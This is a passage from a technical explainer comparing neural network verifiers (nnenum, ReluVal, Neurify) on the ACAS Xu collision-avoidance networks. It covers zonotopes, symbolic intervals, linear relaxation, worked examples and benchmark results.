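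The zonotope matches the star set exactly until a split adds an inequality to the star set, which nnenum leaves out of the zonotope. After the cut along α₁ + α₂ = 0, the true range of α₁ + α₂ + 1 on the "on" piece is 1 to 3, but the zonotope still gives −1 to 3. Leaving the inequality out is safe because a cut only removes points from the star set, so the zonotope still contains it. If every point in the zonotope has a positive value at a neuron, so does every point in the star set.

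The zonotope check is therefore an overapproximation used inside an exact method. If the zonotope is too large, the verifier may solve a linear program it could have avoided, but the error does not affect the star set or the verdict. *nnenum* later gained a second mode that relies on overapproximation, and according to Bak this mode also benefits from the improvements to the exact one.

The check helped most on the small input regions. On property 3 with N1,1 it cut the time from 116 seconds to 80, and in Bak, Dohmen and colleagues' counts for N1,6 it cut the number of linear programs from 91,762 to 11,152. But the number of instances solved within ten minutes stayed at 147. On some of the large regions the check made nnenum slightly slower. Property 1 on N2,4, for example, went from 383 seconds to 412. Bak and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on hard instances to the zonotope's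 growing error. Once the zonotope is much larger than the star set, its range includes zero at almost every neuron, which makes the check inconclusive there.

### Bounds for a whole layer at once

The basic algorithm finds a neuron's range only when it reaches that neuron. By then, earlier neurons in the same layer may have split the set many times. If five of them have each doubled the number of sets, the algorithm has to check the next neuron on all 32 sets, even if its ReLU is on for every one.

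nnenum instead checks all 50 neurons at the start of the layer. If a ReLU is on throughout a set, it is also on throughout every piece of that set, so one check can replace 32. The algorithm stores the answer and never has to check that neuron again in that layer.

Some early checks are wasted. If a neuron can have either sign, nnenum has to find its range again in each piece after a later split, because the split may have settled the sign. Storing and copying the bounds also takes time and memory. Even so, the change reduced the time for property 3 on N1,1 from 80 seconds to 58 and let nnenum solve five more instances. Tran and colleagues' algorithm also finds all the ranges at the start of a layer, but it doesn't update them after splits within the layer.

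### Shrinking the zonotope after a split

Instead of ignoring the new inequality altogether, nnenum can use it to make the zonotope smaller. Let each αᵢ range over its own interval from lᵢ to uᵢ, instead of always from −1 to 1. After a split, nnenum can narrow these intervals as long as the resulting box still contains P, the polytope of inputs that belong to the star set. The largest value of v·x then becomes

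v·c + Σ max(lᵢ(v·gᵢ), uᵢ(v·gᵢ))

and the smallest has min in place of max. Since the zonotope and the star set now have the same c and G, nnenum can store one copy for both.

Bak and colleagues tried two ways to narrow the intervals. The one that needs less computation uses only the newest inequality, f·α ≤ g, and solves no linear programs. The algorithm starts at the corner of the box where f·α is smallest. If f·α exceeds g even there, no point in the box satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, the algorithm moves each coordinate in turn away from the corner, keeping the others at the corner, until f·α reaches g. If this happens before the coordinate reaches the opposite side of the box, the algorithm can move that side in.

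For example, take the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and the inequality

α₁ + 3α₂ ≤ −1

Both coefficients are positive, so the smallest value is at (−1, −1), where the left-hand side is −4.

- **Moving α₁:** with α₂ = −1, the equation α₁ − 3 = −1 gives α₁ = 2. This is beyond the edge of the box, so the interval for α₁ stays the same.
- **Moving α₂:** with α₁ = −1, the equation −1 + 3α₂ = −1 gives α₂ = 0. The upper bound for α₂ falls from 1 to 0.

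The new box is [−1, 1] × [−1, 0], half the size of the old one. The other half can be safely discarded because the inequality fails for any α₂ above 0, even with α₁ at its most favourable value.

For a neuron with input 2 + α₁ − 2α₂, the old box gave a range of −1 to 5, which left the input's sign undecided. The new box gives a range of 1 to 5, so the neuron is on and the verifier has one fewer linear program to solve.

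The slower method finds the smallest box that contains P by minimising and maximising each αᵢ with linear programs. This takes ten linear programs for five inputs, but it uses all the inequalities together and can find reductions that the faster method misses. In the two-neuron example, the path with the first ReLU off and the second one on has the inequalities α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. Each inequality alone cuts the square along a diagonal and leaves a triangle that still touches all four sides, so the faster method can't shrink the box. Together, the inequalities leave only the bottom quarter of the square, so the linear programs reduce the upper bound of α₂ to 0.

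Even so, the geometric method was faster than linear programs on all three instances in the table. For property 1 on N1,1, the time fell from 129 seconds without shrinking to 65 with linear programs and 50 with geometry. For property 3 on the same network, the time stayed at 58 seconds with geometry but rose to 103 with linear programs.

The 2024 counts from Bak and colleagues help explain this. For property 3 on N1,6, tightening the box with linear programs cut the number of linear programs needed for the neurons' ranges from 11,152 to 3,382, but the tightening itself took another 12,765. The total rose on all seven instances, even though this version kept points on the edges of the box to avoid some of the linear programs. All seven used the small input regions of properties 3 and 4, where the plain zonotope already works well. On the larger region of property 1, tightening has more error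 to remove and is more likely to be worth the extra computation. More input dimensions would slow both methods, especially box tightening, which needs two linear programs per dimension.

The same work tested hexatopes and octatopes, two shapes that fit more tightly than a zonotope. An octatope replaces the zonotope's starting box with a polytope whose inequalities each involve at most two variables, with coefficients of 1 or −1. A hexatope is similar, but its inequalities can only limit the difference between two variables. For property 3 on N1,6, octatopes reduced the number of linear programs used to find neuron ranges from 3,382 to 2,571, but keeping the octatopes tight took another 115,200. They don't yet make the verifier faster overall.

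### Sharing the paths between processor cores

Once a set has split, its two pieces are independent, so different processor cores can work on them. In nnenum, each thread keeps its own waiting list and searches it depth-first. The threads regularly share the lengths of their lists, and if one runs out of work, the others move some of their sets to a common queue for it to take. Again, the threads process the same sets in a different order, and the verifier reports "safe" only when none are left.

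Bak and colleagues tested how well path enumeration scales across cores on property 2 with N4,2, a safe instance that no tool in an earlier comparison had solved within 55 minutes. One thread on the laptop followed all 484,555 paths in 655 seconds, or about 740 paths per second. A rented server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds, or more than 30,000 paths per second. The server was a faster machine, so the extra cores account for only part of the 44-fold speedup. But on both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time, up to the number of physical cores. Running two threads on each core helped comparatively little. With all the cores in use, about 90% of the time was still spent moving sets through the network, so coordinating the threads took little time.

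Run times on unsafe instances are less predictable because they depend on when a thread first reaches a violation. Using 12 threads cut the time for property 2 on N2,7 from 30 seconds to 0.9, a much larger gain than six cores could produce by dividing the work evenly. On N3,6, it raised the time for the same property from 2 seconds to 5.

With one thread, the best version solved 166 instances. The remaining 14 were all safe instances of property 1, and each took between 131 and 408 seconds with 12 threads. On the other safe instances of property 1, using 12 threads made nnenum roughly five times faster, so the slowest of the 14, N4,6, would probably have taken about half an hour on one thread.

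## How does ReluVal verify a network with intervals?

ReluVal takes the whole input box at once and computes an outer bound on the network's outputs, using little more than multiplication and addition. If every output within that bound satisfies the rule, the instance is safe. Otherwise, either the network violates the rule or the bound is too loose, so ReluVal cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. It doesn't follow paths or solve linear programs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. To their knowledge, it was the first system to prove properties of neural networks with interval arithmetic.

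### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a is in [0, 1] and b is in [2, 3], then b − a is in [1, 3], because its smallest possible value is 2 − 1 and its largest is 3 − 0. For a neuron that multiplies its inputs by weights wᵢ and adds a constant c, where input i lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the bounds are

lower = Σ wᵢlᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over negative weights) + c

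upper = Σ wᵢuᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over negative weights) + c

Multiplying an interval by a negative weight swaps its ends because it reverses the order of the values. The ReLU function never decreases, so it turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The interval at each step contains every value the network can produce there, so the final range is sound.

But the final range is often far too wide. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny steering network. Its inputs are the distance d to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach a, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2d + 3a, the other computes d + a, and the output is the first minus the second. The output must not exceed 20.

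Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output range is

[11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]

This doesn't prove the rule, but the output can never be 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when d = 6 and a = 5, while the second falls to 5 only when d = 4 and a = 1. The output equals d + 2a, which ranges from 6 to 16.

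Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) gives the extreme case of subtracting an interval from itself. The answer should be zero, but [0, 1] − [0, 1] comes out as [−1, 1]. The error also grows when the result of one calculation feeds into the next, as it does in a network with six hidden layers.

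### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal reduces this error by giving each neuron two linear functions of the network's inputs, L(x) and U(x), with the neuron's value always between them. In the steering network, L and U are both 2d + 3a for the first neuron and both d + a for the second. ReluVal subtracts the second expression from the first to get d + 2a before substituting the input ranges, which produces the exact answer [6, 16].

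In the first layer, L and U are both equal to the neuron's weighted sum of the inputs. In later layers, the rules are the same as for plain intervals, with functions in place of numbers:

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢUᵢ (over negative weights) + c

U = Σ wᵢUᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢLᵢ (over negative weights) + c

These steps add no error, and terms in the same input can cancel. ReluVal finds the largest and smallest values of L and U over the box with the same formula nnenum uses for its zonotopes.

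Next comes the ReLU. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, set out three cases:

- **L is never negative over the box.** The ReLU is on throughout, and L and U stay as they are.
- **U is never positive over the box.** The ReLU is off throughout, and L and U both become zero.
- **Neither is true.** ReluVal treats the neuron as unstable and sets L to zero. U stays as it is if it is never negative. Otherwise, ReluVal replaces U with its largest value over the box, which is a constant.

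The replacement is necessary because the ReLU's output is never below zero, so U is not an upper bound at inputs where it is negative. The constant is valid everywhere, but it loses the information about which inputs produce the large values, so the dependency problem returns for that neuron. In the first layer, where L and U are equal, this happens to every unstable neuron. ReluVal's successor Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), keeps part of this information by using a sloping line instead.

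Another weakness, which Kern and colleagues point out, is that symbolic intervals can treat a hidden neuron as being at both ends of its range at once, though they prevent this for inputs. Suppose an unstable neuron h has the bounds 0 and 2. The next layer computes h + 1 and h, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The output is always 1, but its upper bound is 3 because the calculation uses 3 for the first value and 0 for the second.

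They remedy this by treating some of the unstable neurons as extra variables, which can then cancel as inputs do. On the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, with one thread and a limit of 60 seconds each, their verifier solved 178 in 53 seconds in total. Without the extra variables, it solved 169 and took 1,391 seconds. It also used tighter ReLU bounds than ReluVal, so these times are not ReluVal's, but they show how much the remaining dependency can slow verification.

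### Splitting the input

When the bounds for the whole box are too loose, ReluVal splits the box and keeps a list of the pieces still to check. For each box on the list, it does the following:

1. Compute the symbolic bounds on the outputs. If they obey the rule, discard the box.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the box's midpoint. If the output breaks the rule, report the midpoint as a counterexample.
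3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along one input and put both halves on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the instance is safe. Cutting a box helps because narrower input ranges give tighter output bounds, and because a ReLU that was unstable over a large box often stays on or stays off throughout a smaller one.

An ACAS Xu box can have up to five sides to cut. To choose one, ReluVal estimates how strongly the output depends on each input. It works backwards from the output, multiplying by the weights and ReLU slopes along the way. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and for an unstable neuron ReluVal uses the interval [0, 1]. This gives a gradient interval for each input, which contains every rate at which the output can change with that input anywhere in the box.

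The smear score combines this with the width of the input's range:

smear(xⱼ) = (largest absolute value in the gradient interval for xⱼ) × (width of the range of xⱼ)

The score for xⱼ is an upper limit on how much the output can change when xⱼ moves across its whole range and the other inputs stay fixed. ReluVal splits the range of the input with the highest score. If there are several outputs, Liu and colleagues add up each input's scores across the outputs.

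Kern and colleagues argue that the smear score is a poor measure because an input can greatly affect the output without causing much error in the bound, for example if all the neurons it feeds are always on. They instead score each input by how much it contributes to the ranges of the unstable neurons, where the error arises. Without this rule, their verifier solved 177 instances instead of 178, and its total time rose from 53 to 346 seconds.

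ReluVal can also use the gradient interval to avoid cutting an input's range. If the interval contains only positive or only negative values, the output always rises or always falls with that input. The largest and smallest outputs must then occur at the ends of the range, so ReluVal can replace the range with its two endpoints. Wang and colleagues call this the monotonicity check.

Testing the midpoint takes little computation, but the midpoint is not especially likely to be a violation. Kern and colleagues instead test the corner of the box where the symbolic upper bound is largest, which their verifier has already found while computing the bound. This change cut the total time for the 45 unsafe instances from 26 seconds to 13. The choice of test point cannot affect a "safe" verdict, which depends only on the bounds.

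### The two-neuron example

The example from the earlier sections has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The rule is y ≤ 2.5.

Over the whole square, the input to each ReLU ranges from −2 to 2. Both neurons are unstable, so ReluVal sets their lower bounds to 0 and replaces their upper bounds with 2. This gives a first bound on y of [0, 4]. The true maximum is 2. y cannot reach 4 because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1).

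The bound doesn't prove the rule, and the midpoint (0, 0) gives y = 0, which isn't a violation, so ReluVal has to cut the square. The gradient interval is [0, 2] for x₁ and [−1, 1] for x₂. Both input ranges have width 2, so the smear scores are 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 1 × 2 = 2 for x₂, and ReluVal cuts x₁ first. After that, the scores are tied whenever the box is twice as long in x₂ as in x₁. Cutting the longer side in a tie makes the cuts alternate between the two inputs.

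| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Upper bound on h₁ | Upper bound on h₂ | Largest y allowed by the bounds | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | cut x₁ |
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | cut x₂ |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 3 | cut x₁ |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 2 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 3 | cut x₂ |
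| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 2.5 | proved |

The last five rows each have a mirror image with x₂ negative. The proof therefore ends with seven boxes: one on the left, three at the top right and three at the bottom right. ReluVal analyses 13 boxes in total, including the six it cuts. Path enumeration needed only four paths for the same proof but had to solve eight to ten linear programs.

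If the rule is y ≤ 5, the first bound of 4 already proves it, and a single box is enough.

These counts leave out the monotonicity check, which would solve this example without any cuts. The gradient interval for x₁ has no negative values, so y is largest when x₁ = 1. (Wang and colleagues require the gradient to be strictly positive or strictly negative, but the argument also works if it can be zero.) On that edge, the ReLU inputs are 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, which are never negative, so both ReLUs are on and y is exactly 2. The check helps much less on the ACAS Xu networks.

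Testing midpoints can be slow to find a violation. If the rule is changed to y ≤ 1.5, the network violates it at (1, 1), where y = 2. With the same alternating cuts, no midpoint breaks this rule until ReluVal has made five cuts in a row towards the right-hand edge. After two cuts, the upper bound on the top right quarter is x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is largest at (1, 1). Testing that corner, as Kern and colleagues do, would find the violation immediately.

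### Why a proof needs a margin

Unlike the number of paths, the number of boxes depends on the margin. In the example, again without the monotonicity check, the counts are:

| Rule | Margin | Final boxes |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 5 | 3 | 1 |
| y ≤ 3 | 1 | 3 |
| y ≤ 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| y ≤ 2.25 | 0.25 | 11 |
| y ≤ 2 | 0 | never finishes |

The last rule is true, but ReluVal can't prove it by cutting. If the box in the corner at (1, 1) has width b in x₂, the value entering the second ReLU, x₁ − x₂, can be as large as b, so the bound on y is 2 + b. Each cut through x₂ halves b but never makes it zero, so ReluVal always has to cut the corner box again.

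Wang and colleagues prove a general result about how quickly the error shrinks. Suppose a verifier cuts the range of every input into N equal parts, computes an output range for each of the resulting small boxes, and combines these ranges. The combined range is wider than the network's true output range by at most

2L·w(X)/N

Here w(X) is the width of the widest input range, and L is a constant that depends on the network. The output range from the interval calculation is never wider than L times w(X). Such a constant exists for every finite ReLU network, because a ReLU never widens an interval and each layer's weights widen one by at most a fixed factor. The proof uses plain intervals, but it also applies to ReluVal's symbolic bounds, which are never looser.

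The error therefore falls to zero as N grows. For a safe instance with margin m, the error is too small to prevent a proof once N is at least 2L·w(X)/m. If m is zero, no value of N is guaranteed to be large enough.

This guarantees eventual success but is a poor estimate of running time. In the example, L is 4 and w(X) is 2, so a margin of 0.5 requires N = 32, or 1,024 equal boxes. ReluVal needs only seven because it stops cutting a box once it has proved the rule there. With five inputs, N = 32 would mean more than 33 million boxes.

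Researchers disagree on whether to call this method complete. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes ReluVal as complete, while Kern and colleagues say that their own verifier, which also splits only the inputs, is not. The disagreement is about instances with no margin, which exactly touch the limit, because only these can keep ReluVal running forever. If a safe instance has a positive margin, splitting the inputs enough times will prove it safe. If an unsafe instance breaks the rule by some positive amount, nearby inputs break it too, so ReluVal will eventually reach a box that contains only violations, and its midpoint will be a counterexample. In practice, ReluVal also stops after a preset number of iterations. Path enumeration doesn't need a margin, at least in exact arithmetic, because the number of paths is finite.

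### ReluVal against Reluplex in 2018

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, then the leading verifier for these networks. The running times show where interval methods did well from the start and where they struggled, although both programs are now mainly of historical interest.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
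| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

ReluVal was faster on all ten properties. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but the speed-up varied greatly between properties. Reluplex's total time is only about six times ReluVal's, although the true ratio is higher because two Reluplex runs timed out. The comparison also favours ReluVal in some respects. ReluVal checked boxes in parallel on a multi-core server, whereas Reluplex doesn't run in parallel, and Katz and colleagues described their program as a proof of concept.

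ReluVal's clearest success was on Property 1, where it proved all 45 instances in about four hours, compared with more than five days for Reluplex. Property 9 took more than four hours on a single network.

Property 2 accounts for two-thirds of ReluVal's total time. Wang and colleagues left out N4,2 and N5,3, where Reluplex had reported false counterexamples because of rounding errors. ReluVal rounds its bounds outwards to avoid such errors. Of the other 34 networks, N3,3 satisfies the property and 33 violate it. ReluVal spent almost an hour per network on average, even though a single counterexample was enough to settle each of those 33. The midpoint test probably explains part of this, since a box can contain violations while its midpoint satisfies the property.

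Wang and colleagues added five properties of their own, and ReluVal's largest speed-up over Reluplex was on one of these. That property uses the same input region as property 2, but requires "clear of conflict" to be the best option on N3,3. ReluVal took 0.1 seconds and Reluplex took 2,556 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with a standard attack that starts from random inputs and follows the network's gradient towards a violation. ReluVal found a counterexample in each of 40 unsafe instances. The attack found one in 24 of them with 50 starting points per instance, and in six with ten.

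ReluVal can also continue after it finds a counterexample and map which inputs are safe. In one test on N4,1, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and the rule required a strong right turn. ReluVal split the range into 262,144 pieces and found that the network satisfied the rule up to about 6,402 feet and violated it beyond that. Each of the three tests of this kind varied only one input. With five varying inputs, the number of pieces could become very large, whereas star sets can describe the violating inputs exactly with one polytope per path.

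Wang and colleagues measured how much each of ReluVal's three main techniques contributed. Depth here means the number of successive cuts that lead to a box.

| Technique | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the cut by smear score | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity check | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

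Wang and colleagues report both depth figures for symbolic intervals, and the running-time figure for the smear score, as the largest reductions they observed. Symbolic intervals made by far the biggest difference, and ReluVal would hardly be usable without them. A modest reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each extra level of cuts can double the number of boxes. Twenty levels can produce about a million boxes, compared with about a thousand for ten levels.

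## How does Neurify tighten the bounds and split neurons?

Neurify bounds an unstable neuron from above with a sloping line, so the bound still depends on the inputs, whereas ReluVal uses a constant. When the bounds are too loose to prove the rule, Neurify picks one unstable ReLU and analyses its "on" and "off" cases separately, rather than cutting the input box in two as ReluVal does. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* calls the first technique symbolic linear relaxation and the second directed constraint refinement.

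### Symbolic linear relaxation

Suppose the value entering a ReLU is a linear function Eq of the network's inputs, and that over the box it ranges from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. ReluVal places the neuron's output between 0 and u. Neurify uses two parallel lines:

lower bound = u/(u − l) · Eq

upper bound = u/(u − l) · (Eq − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). The graph is flat and then rises, so it never goes above this line. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Since the slope is between 0 and 1, this line is below Eq when Eq is positive and below zero when Eq is negative, so it never goes above the graph.

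The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at Eq = 0, where the true output is 0 and the line gives

−l·u/(u − l)

The lower line is wrong by the same amount at both ends of the range. ReluVal's upper bound is wrong by u wherever the ReLU is off. Neurify's largest error is always smaller, because it equals u multiplied by −l/(u − l), which is less than 1. How much smaller depends on the neuron:

| l | u | Largest error of ReluVal's upper bound | Largest error of Neurify's upper bound |
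|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.095 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Neurify improves on ReluVal most for neurons that are almost always on. ReluVal discards all its information about such a neuron because a few inputs switch it off, while Neurify's linear approximation stays close to the true output.

No other straight lines have a smaller maximum error. An upper line must be at or above the graph at both endpoints, so at Eq = 0 it can't be lower than the line joining those endpoints. A lower line must be at or below zero at Eq = 0. Making it steeper increases the error at l and making it flatter increases the error at u, so the maximum error is smallest at Neurify's slope, where the two errors are equal.

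But the lower line can be negative, even though a ReLU's output cannot. ReluVal's lower bound of 0 is tighter wherever Eq is negative, so, as Liu and colleagues note, Neurify's range for a neuron is not always contained in ReluVal's.

Brix and Noll (2020), in *Debona*, a partial rewrite of Neurify, argue that the largest error is the wrong thing to minimise. They minimise the sum of the errors at the two ends. For a lower line with slope m through the origin, that sum is

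−m·l + (u − m·u) = u − m(u + l)

If u is larger than −l, the sum is smallest at slope m = 1, so the lower bound is Eq. If u is smaller than −l, the sum is smallest at m = 0, which gives ReluVal's lower bound. Kern and colleagues use the same rule in their input-splitting verifier for ACAS Xu.

Neurify's developers report that symbolic linear relaxation cuts 59.64% more of the overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, the relaxation also produced output ranges less than half as wide as those from interval arithmetic. Small improvements in the early layers matter most because each later layer can magnify earlier errors.

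### Neurons in deeper layers

The formulas above assume that Eq is known exactly, which is true until the first layer with unstable neurons. After that, two different functions usually bound a neuron's input, L from below and U from above, as in ReluVal. Neurify relaxes each function using its own range. If L is never positive over the box, the new lower bound is zero. If U is never negative, U is unchanged.

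For example, suppose L ranges from −4 to 1 and U from −1 to 4. If the neuron were given a single range from −4 to 4, both lines would have a maximum error of 2. Using separate ranges gives the upper line a slope of 4/5 and the lower line a slope of 1/5, which reduces the maximum error of each to 0.8.

According to Brix and Noll, however, the program doesn't do this. It keeps L and U parallel, with only a constant between them, and uses the single wide range for both. This makes the bounds on an individual neuron looser, but when the same hidden neuron reaches a later one by two routes, the program can combine the two contributions before computing any bounds. In the earlier example of subtracting h from h + 1, it would get exactly 1, where ReluVal's upper bound was 3. Kern and colleagues point out that some methods get this benefit without parallel lines by tracing each bound back through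 the layers, which takes more computation. The extra variables in their own verifier also work with lines that aren't parallel, though they reduce the problem less.

According to Henriksen (2019), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, ReluVal and Neurify both began with separate functions, and later versions switched to the parallel form. The published formulas therefore may not match what a given copy of Neurify computes.

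### Directed constraint refinement

Neurify starts with the whole input box and no ReLUs fixed. For each case, it does the following:

1. Compute the symbolic bounds, then use a linear program to look for an input at which those bounds allow a violation. If there is none, the case is safe.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the linear program found. If the output breaks the rule, the instance is unsafe and the search ends.
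3. Otherwise, rank the unstable neurons by output gradient, meaning how strongly the output can change with the value entering each neuron. Choose the highest.
4. Split the case in two, one with that ReLU on and one with it off, and return to step 1 for each.

If every case turns out to be safe, so is the instance.

For property 3, the linear program checks whether the box contains an input x where the lower bound on the clear-of-conflict score is at most the upper bound on each of the other four scores. This gives four inequalities in five variables, and each split adds another inequality. All of them must hold at the same x, which rules out some false alarms that comparing the scores' ranges separately would produce.

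Splitting on a neuron whose input is known exactly adds Eq ≥ 0 to one case and Eq ≤ 0 to the other. In a deeper layer, where only L and U are known, a sound verifier must use the weaker conditions U ≥ 0 and L ≤ 0. The split removes the error that this neuron's ReLU would have added, but the error already in its input remains until the verifier splits the earlier neurons responsible for it. Fixing one ReLU also tightens the bounds on the layers after it, and some of the neurons there may become stable.

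The candidate in step 2 is more useful than ReluVal's midpoint because the linear program selects it as a possible violation, but it can still fall just short of being one. Henriksen's verifier, VeriNet, searches around each failed candidate by following the network's gradient. On image networks, VeriNet found every known violation in under a second, while Neurify ran for an hour on several of them without an answer.

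Another weakness is that the ranking in step 3 measures how much a neuron influences the output, but not how much error its relaxation causes. For a neuron with a range of −0.01 to 5, the relaxation error is at most about 0.01, compared with 2.5 for a range of −5 to 5. Splitting the first neuron therefore achieves very little, even if its gradient is high. VeriNet instead ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the output bounds. It was usually 5 to 30 times faster than Neurify on the harder safe instances, though its other changes may account for part of the speedup.

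### The two-neuron example

In the running example, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The rule is y ≤ 2.5.

Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so the slope is 2/4 = 1/2 and the bounds are

(x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

(x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding them cancels x₂:

x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2

The first bound on y is therefore [−1, 3]. ReluVal's was [0, 4] and the true range is [0, 2], so Neurify's bound is tighter above and looser below. Only the upper end matters for this rule. (Brix and Noll's rule doesn't settle the lower end here, because u = −l and every slope from 0 to 1 has the same sum of errors. A slope of 0 would give the exact minimum of 0, while a slope of 1 would give −2.)

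An upper bound of 3 isn't enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. The linear program returns a point with x₁ = 1, such as (1, 0), but the network's output there is 2, so the point isn't a counterexample. Neurify therefore has to split a neuron. Both neurons have the same gradient, so we split h₁ first.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Reached at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing fixed | x₁ + 2 | 3 | x₁ = 1 | split h₁ |
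| h₁ off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | (1, −1) | proved |
| h₁ on | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | (1, 1) | split h₂ |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ | 2 | (1, 0) | proved |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) | proved |

Neurify's proof ends with three cases and takes five linear programs. Path enumeration needed four paths and eight to ten linear programs, and ReluVal needed seven boxes and no linear programs. Neurify has one fewer case than path enumeration because the case with h₁ off is already safe while h₂ is still unstable, so the two paths inside that case don't need to be checked separately.

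Changing the limit shows how each method responds to the margin:

| Rule | Margin | ReluVal's final boxes | Neurify's final cases | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| y ≤ 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| y ≤ 2.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| y ≤ 2.25 | 0.25 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| y ≤ 2 | 0 | never finishes | 3 | 4 |

As before, ReluVal's counts leave out the monotonicity check. In exact arithmetic, Neurify can prove the last rule even though it has no margin, because fixing both ReLUs removes all the error.

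In the worked example on the poster for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Neurify also disproves the unsafe rule y ≤ 1.5 without splitting anything. The linear program maximizes the violation, which gives a point with x₁ = 1. Every such point has y = 2, so the first candidate is a real counterexample. ReluVal needed five cuts before a midpoint broke the same rule.

### Neuron splitting carried to the end

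Splitting all n unstable neurons in a network gives at most 2ⁿ cases, none of which has any error left. Neurify's developers prove this, and Henriksen gives it as the reason Neurify is complete while ReluVal, strictly speaking, is not.

If Neurify split neurons until every ReLU was fixed, each case would be a single path, and this would be path enumeration. Neurify does less work than path enumeration only when it can stop splitting early. A case proved safe after three splits may contain thousands of paths, and Neurify verifies them all with one linear program.

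When Neurify can't stop early, it does more work than path enumeration. It analyses each case before splitting it, so if it ended with one case per path, it would have analysed almost twice as many cases as there are paths. For the 484,555 paths of property 2 on N4,2, that would mean at least 969,109 analyses, each with its own bounds and linear program. The order of the splits can add more cases. Neurify may split a neuron in the last layer while earlier ones are still unstable, and the bounds can then be too loose to show that no input produces that combination of neuron states. Path enumeration never creates such empty sets.

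The value of early stopping depends on how tight the bounds are and how much margin the rule leaves. Neurify's developers plotted running time against search depth, the number of successive splits, and found that time grows exponentially with depth.

### Neurify's results on ACAS Xu

The developers tested Neurify on the original ten properties and the five that Wang and colleagues had added for ReluVal. Neurify settled every instance within the one-hour limit on a server with eight processor cores. The last two columns show how many times faster it was than the two earlier verifiers.

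| Property | Neurify (seconds) | Against ReluVal | Against Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 32 | over 967 |
| 2 | 16,492 | 7.1 | over 8 |
| 3 | 601 | 32 | 58 |
| 4 | 55 | 8.1 | 255 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 | 1,086 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 31 | 148,872 |
| 7 | 564 | 16 | over 154 |
| 8 | 33 | 1.2 | 1,302 |
| 9 | 921 | 17 | 126 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 20,416 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 45 | 7,089 |
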